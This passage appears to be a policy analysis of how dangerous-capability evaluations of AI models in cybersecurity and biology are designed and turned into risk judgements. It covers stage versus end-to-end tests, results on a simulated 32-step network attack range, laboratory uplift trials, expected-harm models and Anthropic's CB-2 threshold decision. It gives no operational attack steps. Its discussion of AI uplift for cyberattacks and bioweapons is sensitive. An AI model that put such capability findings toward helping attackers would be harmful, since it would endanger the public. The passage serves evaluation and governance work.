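Evaluators should check that the gap isn't due to chance before trying to explain it. With a true rate of 33%, ten attempts would produce one success or none about 11% of the time, and five or more about 20% of the time. With 100 attempts, results as low as 10% or as high as 50% would be very unlikely. Carried errors and correlated abilities can also cancel each other out, so a result close to 33% doesn't prove that the stages are independent.

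### A practice network as a check

Cybersecurity evaluators can compare stage tests with end-to-end tests because they can safely run a whole attack. AISI's practice network, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company (Folkerts et al., 2026). AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps are grouped into nine milestones, and a model gets credit for each one it reaches even if it doesn't finish the attack. Evaluators run the test several times, with a budget of up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

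| Model | Average steps reached, out of 32 | Complete runs, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first report | 22 | 3 |

The runs completed an average of 22 steps, or 69% of the sequence, but far fewer than 69% of the runs finished. In a later evaluation that Anterola and colleagues cite, Mythos Preview completed six of ten runs. With so few runs, the increase from three complete runs to six could be due to chance.

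Success rates on isolated tasks would have led to a large underestimate of Claude Mythos Preview's end-to-end performance. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of expert-level tasks that each test a particular skill, and it finished the end-to-end test three times in ten. If it had a 73% chance at each of the nine milestones, it would finish about 6% of the time, and with the same chance at each of the 32 steps, it would finish about once in 24,000 attempts.

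This comparison is unfair to the stage tests because AISI did not match the expert tasks to the steps, many of which may be much easier than those tasks. It still shows the danger of using one test's average as the success rate for every stage. The prediction then depends mostly on how many stages the evaluator divides the pathway into, which here changes it more than a thousandfold.

Even with estimates for particular phases, Anterola and colleagues' placeholder for a related attack was only 8.4%, compared with 60% for Mythos Preview's later runs on the range. Part of the gap is probably because the model starts with network access on the range and faces no defenders.

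A failed stage test can also mislead evaluators. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that Kimi K3 never reached the most severe outcome in 41 tasks on exploiting browser software, while the leading models reached it in 20 on average. Kimi K3 still completed the practice network once in ten attempts. An evaluator who had treated the browser tasks as a necessary stage would have wrongly concluded that the model could not complete the network.

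An end-to-end test may not measure a model's ability in later stages if the model gets stuck in an earlier one. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second AISI range, which focused on industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections. AISI therefore drew no firm conclusion about how the model would handle the industrial part. A stage test that started there would have measured this directly.

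More realistic end-to-end tests cost more. The Last Ones has no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a route that works. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests now probably need active defenders, because models have outgrown simpler settings. Adding defenders makes a test much more complex and expensive, and the result then depends partly on how good the defenders are.

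Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a test built around complete attack scenarios, addresses the same weakness. Irregular reports that models often do well on individual tasks but fail to put them in order or to fix problems that their own actions caused. It concludes that tests of individual tasks underestimate operational risk. But the failures it describes seem more likely to make such tests overestimate risk, because task scores overstate what a model can do if it passes the tasks but cannot combine them.

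### What biological trials have supplied

According to Anterola and colleagues, The Last Ones has no biological equivalent, because no biological test combines coverage of the full chain, room for models to improve, and support from several independent groups. Laboratory trials allow a more limited comparison.

When Hong and colleagues planned Active Site's trial, they assumed that success at two of the three core tasks would be moderately correlated. Multiplying their expected task rates gives a 13% completion rate for people with only the internet, and the assumed correlation raised it to 18.8%. Only 6.6% of that group finished, mainly because two of the tasks were much harder than expected.

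The assumption about correlation was sound, and may even have been too cautious, because successes clustered in the same people. If successes were independent apart from the rule that cell culture had to come before virus production, the observed task rates would predict that about 2% of people would finish, a third of the actual figure. Only five people finished, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but this result looks more like the 50% case than the 10% case. It provides little evidence about handovers, because the tasks were separate.

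Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* for tests that cover more of the chain. They reviewed four early studies of whether AI models help people plan a biological attack. One had no internet-only group, so it could not show what the models added. In another, the developer reported minor uplift without enough detail to judge it. The other two were the OpenAI and RAND planning trials, which found no statistically significant uplift. Three of the four involved the same contractor, so a mistake in how that contractor viewed the problem could have affected all three.

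Peppin and colleagues recommended more precise threat models, clear controls and realistic conditions. They also wanted researchers to study the link between better information and success at later stages, which they said nobody had tested. Without evidence about that link, a study of planning can't show how much more likely an attack has become.

Later trials met some of these demands. Zhang and colleagues included an internet-only condition and found large gains on digital tasks. Novices scored 5.1% without AI models and 27.7% with them on the Virology Capabilities Test, and 10.4% and 41.3% on a similar test about human pathogens. Active Site's trial had a control group and took place in a real laboratory, but found no significant gain in completion. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this evidence, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis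 than for physical work.

That is a reasonable reading, but the two trials had different participants, tasks and time limits, and Active Site's trial could have missed a substantial effect. A better test would have the same people complete a digital stage and then do the physical work that depends on it. The review also suggests that people with some university biology may benefit more than novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. Neither trial can test this because both recruited novices.

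Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024 posed no immediate risk. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that nobody had shown these models to have a dangerous capability. It was much weaker evidence that the models lacked one, because the trials were small and covered only planning and access to information. Critics of AI risk claims tend to ask for proof that a model is dangerous, while a developer deciding whether to add safeguards needs evidence that it isn't, and an inconclusive trial can fail to provide either.

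### Which test to use

| Situation | Test to prefer | Reason | Sign that it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine screening of a new model | Automated stage tests | Evaluators can run them on every release and repeat them often | A different set-up changes the score sharply, or the model refuses many tasks |
| A suspected bottleneck | A trial that gives half the participants the output of that stage | It shows whether getting past the stage helps people finish | Participants who got the output also had more time for later stages |
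| Agents that chain tasks | An automated sequence without restarts | Stage tests leave out handovers and recovery from errors | Every run stops at the same early point |
| A threshold decision | A harmless end-to-end trial with the actor named in the threshold, plus tests of the likely bottleneck | A success is strong evidence, and the stage results help explain a failure | Hardly anyone in either group finishes, or the model is out of date |
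| A saturated benchmark | A harder test of the same stage, or a sequence if models already pass the stage reliably | Near-perfect scores cannot distinguish between models | The new test is harder for reasons that would not hinder an attacker |

For a threshold decision, evaluators should fix the number of attempts in advance. Anterola and colleagues propose that developers add safeguards once a model's completion rate on The Last Ones is distinguishable from zero. They require the lower end of an exact confidence interval to be above zero so that the decision doesn't depend on one lucky run. However, a single success puts the lower end above zero no matter how many attempts fail, so one complete run is enough to meet the requirement.

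That may be a good rule, since a model is unlikely to complete 32 steps by luck. But the result depends heavily on the number of attempts, so a developer could lower its chance of triggering the rule by running fewer. A model with a true completion rate of 10% would fail all of its first ten attempts about 35% of the time, but all of its first 30 only about 4% of the time.

The token budget matters for the same reason. Models were still improving at the 100-million-token limit, so a model that never finishes within that budget might finish with a larger one.

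### Cost, delay and tiers

Laboratory trials can cost less than benchmarks. According to METR, Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, compared with about $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. The larger difference is time. The trial needed the full attention of four people for more than a year, while developers often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

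Once a benchmark exists, evaluators can run it on a new model cheaply, but it may not stay useful for long. METR points out that many biology benchmarks were valuable mainly for showing that models were worse than experts, and that models often overtake the experts within months. Cyber benchmarks have the same problem. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), the co-founder of a security company says its agents surpassed every public benchmark within four weeks.

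METR proposes running laboratory trials twice a year. Each trial could cover several models, because most of its costs are fixed. The trials would also show whether the benchmark scores still predict what people can do.

A tiered programme could combine this timetable with triggers:

1. Evaluators run automated stage tests on every model, concentrating on the likely bottlenecks.
2. If a model passes a score set in advance, or a test becomes saturated, they run longer automated sequences and planning trials.
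3. If those results are worrying or unclear, they add the model to the next laboratory trial, or bring the trial forward.

The trigger needs to be low. In the five-stage example, a trigger of 90% success at any stage would never send the model to the second tier, even if the model completed half of all sequences. Evaluators should also run the longer sequences on some models that don't reach the trigger, to find out how many dangerous models the first tier misses.

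Some developers already work roughly this way. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether Beam helped novices plan a biological attack more than Kimi K3 did. Graders checked the plans for 14 things a workable protocol should contain. Reflection treats the trial as one piece of evidence and has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

But Reflection also concludes from the planning trial that neither model offers novices material uplift, while acknowledging a small sample and a significant outlier. Those problems make the conclusion less certain. Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 can show whether Beam adds to what a rival already provides, but it would show no difference if both models helped equally. An unclear result like this is a reason to run the next test in a tiered programme.

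Tiers work best when a developer can reverse a release. METR's proposal assumes a company can tighten its safeguards if a later trial reveals a problem, which isn't possible once anyone can download the model. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights, the files needed to run it independently, by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their first results, from a limited set of tests, on 23 July. A week was enough to run a practice network, but a laboratory trial would have taken months. Before a release like that, evaluators have to either finish the slower tests or treat a worrying first-tier result as if the later tiers had confirmed it.

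## Turning test results into a risk judgement

A test can show that an AI model helps people complete one stage, and an evaluator can use the product rule to convert that into a higher chance of completing the pathway. To estimate how much the risk rises, the evaluator also needs to know how many people would try and how much harm a success would do, which capability tests don't measure.

### Expected harm

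Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected harm from one pathway as a product:

Expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The AI model's contribution is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it, added up across all pathways.

A twofold uplift in a trial is not enough to establish whether the danger is large or small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five groups a year attempt a pathway, each has a 0.2% chance of completing it, and each success would kill 10,000 people. The expected harm is 100 deaths a year, and a model that doubles the chance of success adds another 100. If only one group tried every ten years, the same doubling would add two deaths a year.

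AI could also affect the number of attempts. If twice as many groups tried because their odds were better, expected harm would rise fourfold, to 400 deaths a year. A trial would not measure this effect, because the researchers decide how many people take part.

The risk also depends on how a company releases the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 for public access through a company's servers. The factor is lower if only vetted users have access, and can be higher if anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards.

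An average can also hide the rare catastrophes that people fear most. An expected 100 deaths a year could mean 100 deaths every year or a million deaths once in 10,000 years. Rare, extreme events are the main concern in biology, and Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates the total harm when such events cause much of it. They recommend modelling those events separately.

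### Six steps from a test score to a risk estimate

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, describes two current proposals for modelling AI risk. One is the method of Murray and colleagues, which has six steps:

1. Analysts choose scenarios by combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. In cybersecurity this gave 560 combinations, which they cut down by looking at past incidents and plausibility.
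2. They break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage.
3. They estimate each of these values for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. They choose indicators of what an AI model can do, usually benchmarks. A good indicator still has room for models to improve, has the research community's acceptance, and uses tasks relevant to the scenario.
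5. Experts estimate how each value would change if attackers had a model that reached a given level on the indicator.
6. A computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and combines them into a range for the total harm.

The fifth step estimates how much a model's help at one stage changes the risk. Experts judge how likely an attacker would be to complete the stage if a given task were the hardest that the model could reliably solve. Each expert answers alone, discusses the answers with the others and then revises. They repeat this for tasks at about five levels of difficulty, so that analysts can later look up the probability that matches a new model's score without asking the experts again. The link between score and risk is the experts' opinion, even though the result can look like a measurement.

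Murray and colleagues tested whether an expert would notice altered probabilities. They changed three of the 12 that they sent to a cybersecurity specialist, and he objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but he was only one person, and his field has many past incidents to compare against. Biosecurity experts may be less reliable at this because they have far less evidence to draw on. Virologists also overrated novices in Active Site's trial.

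The method is also slow, since one scenario can take scarce experts up to a month of part-time work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* had nine experts estimate the uplift in a single scenario and used AI models as simulated experts to produce estimates at scale. When Murray and colleagues compared the two approaches, the simulated experts rated models that had mastered a common hacking benchmark as substantially less useful to attackers than the human experts did.

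### A numerical estimate for biology

The GovAI report *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) quantifies one narrow biological threat, an epidemic caused by an individual or a very small group. Its model multiplies six quantities.

| Quantity | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| People with the relevant education and money | Strong, with direct data |
| Share who could do the laboratory work | Weak, because experts disagree |
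| Share of those who would also succeed outside ideal conditions | Moderate, with no direct data |
| Share who would try in a given year | Weak, though governments may know more |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | Weak |
| Deaths if it does | Strong for natural epidemics, none for deliberate ones |

Tests of AI models mainly inform the second and third rows. For the other rows, Righetti used case studies, comparisons with other kinds of events, interviews, and a survey of 46 subject experts and 22 superforecasters.

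The main estimate assumes an AI model that enables another 10% of science graduates to do the laboratory work and helps people write plans that satisfy an expert panel. Without new safeguards, the annual chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1.0%, which Righetti equates to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. The 90% ranges are 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI model and 0.15% to 13% with it.

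These ranges overlap heavily, but much of the uncertainty affects both figures equally, so the ratio between them, which measures AI's effect, is more reliable than either figure alone. If Righetti had overestimated the share of people who would try by a factor of ten, both figures would fall tenfold and AI would still multiply the risk by about seven. The ratio still depends on some weak assumptions, including that AI would double the share of people without a biology doctorate who try.

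That assumption matters because the effects of skill and willingness multiply. When Righetti raised only the laboratory success rate of science graduates, to 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. Raising only their willingness to try gave a figure below 33,000, and raising both gave one above 100,000.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and entered their own values. Their median estimates showed a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% a year. This is close to Righetti's result, but the reviewers had already read a draft containing Righetti's estimates. Some of their individual ranges also did not overlap.

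No real model has yet met the condition on which the headline figure is based. In Active Site's trial, a rough 95% interval for the models' effect on the share of participants who completed the core tasks runs from a fall of ten percentage points to a rise of seven, so the models of mid-2025 probably raised that share by less than ten points. But the participants and tasks differed from Righetti's, and newer models make fewer of the mistakes that held people back.

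### Why there is no minimum threshold for biology

Anterola and colleagues wanted a minimum trigger for extra safeguards that every company would share. For cyberattacks, they started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. They calculated that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion, without counting any benefit of AI to defenders. Nearly three-quarters of the increase came from common crimes such as phishing. Excluding those crimes leaves about $18 billion, still far above their $1 billion reference point.

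They chose most of the inputs themselves and describe the result as illustrative. Their proposed floor is a complete run on AISI's practice network. They use the dollar figures to explain why such a run should worry people, but the floor doesn't depend on those figures.

In biology, they could not base any of the three terms in the harm equation on observations. Modern attacks of the kind they modelled are so rare that the number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed a full success rate, and the harm is hypothetical. The lack of attacks does set an upper limit on the risk, as Murray and colleagues point out, but thirty years without an attack would rule out only annual chances above about 10%. Further years of observation would not settle the question quickly either. If AI had already raised the chance from 0.15% to 1% a year, there would still be a 90% chance of seeing no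 attack in the next ten years.

No available indicator could bridge the gap between test results and a risk judgement. The Virology Capabilities Test covers only part of the pathway, and models already score near the maximum on the long written questions about planning. Anthropic's trials with experts come closest to covering the full pathway, but other groups can't replicate them.

The paper therefore describes a possible future floor. Experts would estimate the uplift at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. The floor would apply if the uplift in the chance of success exceeded a preset ratio, such as two, at the 90th percentile of the simulated results. Most of the uplift would also have to come from the stages that now hold attackers back.

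Used alone, the percentile rule could reflect experts' uncertainty more than the AI model's effect. Suppose their best guess is that the model makes no difference, with a 90% range from 0.4 to 2.5 times the baseline. The 90th percentile would then be about twice the baseline, enough to trigger the floor. Anterola and colleagues also refer to statistically significant uplift at the bottleneck stages. Requiring such uplift would prevent this false alarm, but a panel that disagreed widely might then never trigger the floor.

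Even with an eightyfold range, an estimate like Righetti's can help a government decide whether a threat deserves attention. There is still no floor because a floor would have to give the same result for a particular model whoever did the calculation, and the biological evidence can't yet support that.

### How Anthropic rates the risk

Anthropic rates risk in words. In February 2026, it called the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" and rated novel ones "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Such ratings avoid false precision, but a reader can't tell whether "low" means one chance in 100 a year or one in 10,000. Murray and colleagues object that predictions worded this way are hard to prove wrong, so a company learns less from its mistakes.

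The two ratings depended on different evidence. Anthropic was already protecting its most capable models as if they could help with known weapons, so the rating for known weapons relied heavily on filters, access controls and security. The only measure in place for novel weapons was continued monitoring of the models' capabilities, and that rating relied on the finding that the models could not yet help enough with such weapons.

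The evidence about safeguards later turned out to be incomplete. The February rating came during the months when Anthropic's biological filters were off for contractors' chats. The company disclosed this gap in August, according to The Next Web. Better capability tests would not have revealed it.

Outside reviewers have had more access to other parts of Anthropic's reports. METR (2026) used unpublished material to review the February section on AI that automates research, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk. METR's criticism doesn't cover the weapons sections, but it shows why outside checks matter. The trust that helps govern Anthropic can request an external review of the August report, but Mowshowitz noted that it had not done so.

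### The decision on Claude Mythos 5.1

In September 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.1 did not meet CB-2, its threshold for replacing the scarce experts needed to develop a novel weapon. The company said the model produced few new ideas, had poor strategic judgement and poor technical calibration, and made mistakes that took significant expertise to catch.

These weaknesses match what human testers reported. Experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. The three chemists disagreed sharply. None of Anthropic's experts has yet given any model a 4. Scientists on Anthropic's fellowship programme also tried to develop plans with the model, and reviewers found the plans only marginally feasible.

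However, some evidence suggested a higher risk. Experts rated most of the scenarios they developed with the model as largely feasible. In the harmless crop exercise, where generalists' work was hard to tell from specialists', seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. This result is close to what CB-2 describes, because the model seemed to make up for missing expertise. But the specialists were not world-leading experts, and nobody put the strategies into practice.

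Outside reviewers who studied the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably did not meet CB-2. They were less satisfied with how Anthropic had reached that conclusion, because fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the most important exercises. The chemistry panel, for example, had three members. If one in five qualified chemists would have given the model a 4, the top score, a panel of that size would include none of them about half the time. The specific errors that testers described are better evidence than the absence of a top score.

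The reviewers also objected that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological findings, although it gave outsiders a near-final version of the model to test for other risks. They were concerned that Anthropic had added no new automated tests for CB-2 since May, and that one of the existing tests might have given the model too small a budget. Their agreement with the verdict supports it only modestly, because they relied on Anthropic's account and could not check the ratings.

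Anthropic still gave Mythos 5.1 the same expanded biology safeguards as Mythos 5. It has since released a more capable model, which the September decision does not cover. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the newer model scored 85.1% on a protein design test, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1.

### Can one missing stage settle the question?

Critics argued in June 2026 that thresholds like CB-2 favour a verdict of "not crossed". A company needs evidence about nearly the whole route from design to deployment to show that a model has crossed the threshold, and nobody can ethically test that route. But it can argue that the model hasn't crossed the threshold by pointing to a single missing or uncertain stage. This could bias the verdict even if everyone involved is honest.

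If every pathway requires a stage that neither the attackers nor the model can complete, that is a good reason to judge the risk low. The model's failure in a well-run test of a stage is evidence of safety. A company has no such evidence for a stage it hasn't tested, so it would be a mistake to count that stage as a gap in the model's ability.

The number of stages also affects the risk judgement. Suppose a company is 90% confident that a model can provide the necessary help at each of seven stages. If its doubts about the stages are independent, it should be only 48% confident that the model can help with all seven. If it divides each stage in two and remains 90% confident about each half, its overall confidence should fall to 23%, even though the model hasn't changed. The effect is probably smaller in practice, because the doubts usually aren't independent and the company should be more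 confident about half a stage than a whole one. It is still a reason to settle the list of stages before testing begins.

Anthropic's revision of CB-2 strengthened the argument. According to Anterola and colleagues, the company acknowledged in April 2026 that many models already provided "significant help" on a literal reading of the old wording. A model could have met that wording by helping with only part of a project. The new wording covers the whole project, so a model that can't help with one of the stages doesn't meet it.

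But a threshold that describes the end state doesn't have to favour "not crossed", because the result depends on who has the burden of proof. Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High also describe people making weapons, and both companies applied safeguards without conclusive evidence that their models had reached those levels. A company could keep the wording of CB-2 and commit to treating a model as having crossed it unless the evidence rules that out.

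The bias also affected Mythos 5 less than the argument might suggest, because Anthropic added protections despite its verdict. The critics' stronger objection is that Anthropic did so at its own discretion and made no commitment to do the same next time.

### Warning levels before the threshold

The June critics proposed keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels between them. Each level would depend on how far a model had weakened particular bottlenecks, measured by results a company can collect, such as how long people take or how much human correction the model needs. The company would commit in advance to act at each level and would have to justify any decision not to. The proposal does not specify the levels, so the examples below are invented to show how they might work.

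| Level | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model halves the time people need for one bottleneck stage | Run a larger trial |
| 2 | People complete two bottleneck stages twice as often with the model as without it | Limit that kind of help to vetted users |
| 3 | Generalists with the model match specialists across a harmless sequence | Apply the CB-2 safeguards unless further tests rule the capability out |

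Anthropic's crop exercise might already have triggered level 3. Some people would see that as a useful warning and others as proof that the level is too low.

Relative levels have the advantage of not requiring estimates of attempts or deaths. If nothing else changes, doubling the chance of completing a pathway doubles the expected harm, however many people try. But a relative level can't show whether the resulting risk is acceptable, because a negligible risk is still negligible after it doubles. The company also has to update its levels when the bottleneck moves, and it could use the update to loosen them.

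False alarms would be common if every bottleneck had its own trigger. With five independent triggers, each with a 5% chance of going off by mistake, about 23% of harmless models would set off at least one. A company that tested six such models a year would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. Requiring two triggers would reduce the false alarm rate to about 2% per model, but would miss a model that greatly weakened just one critical bottleneck. A better approach is to keep the first level sensitive and respond to it with further testing, since a false alarm would then take time and money but would not cut researchers off from useful help.

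Warning levels could also help attackers, because an announcement that a model had made a particular stage easier would show them where to use it. To limit this, a company could give the full triggers to a government institute before testing, then publish only the level number and its response. The institute could confirm that the company hadn't changed a trigger after seeing the results. Outsiders would still have to trust the institute's judgement about whether the company had chosen the right bottlenecks.
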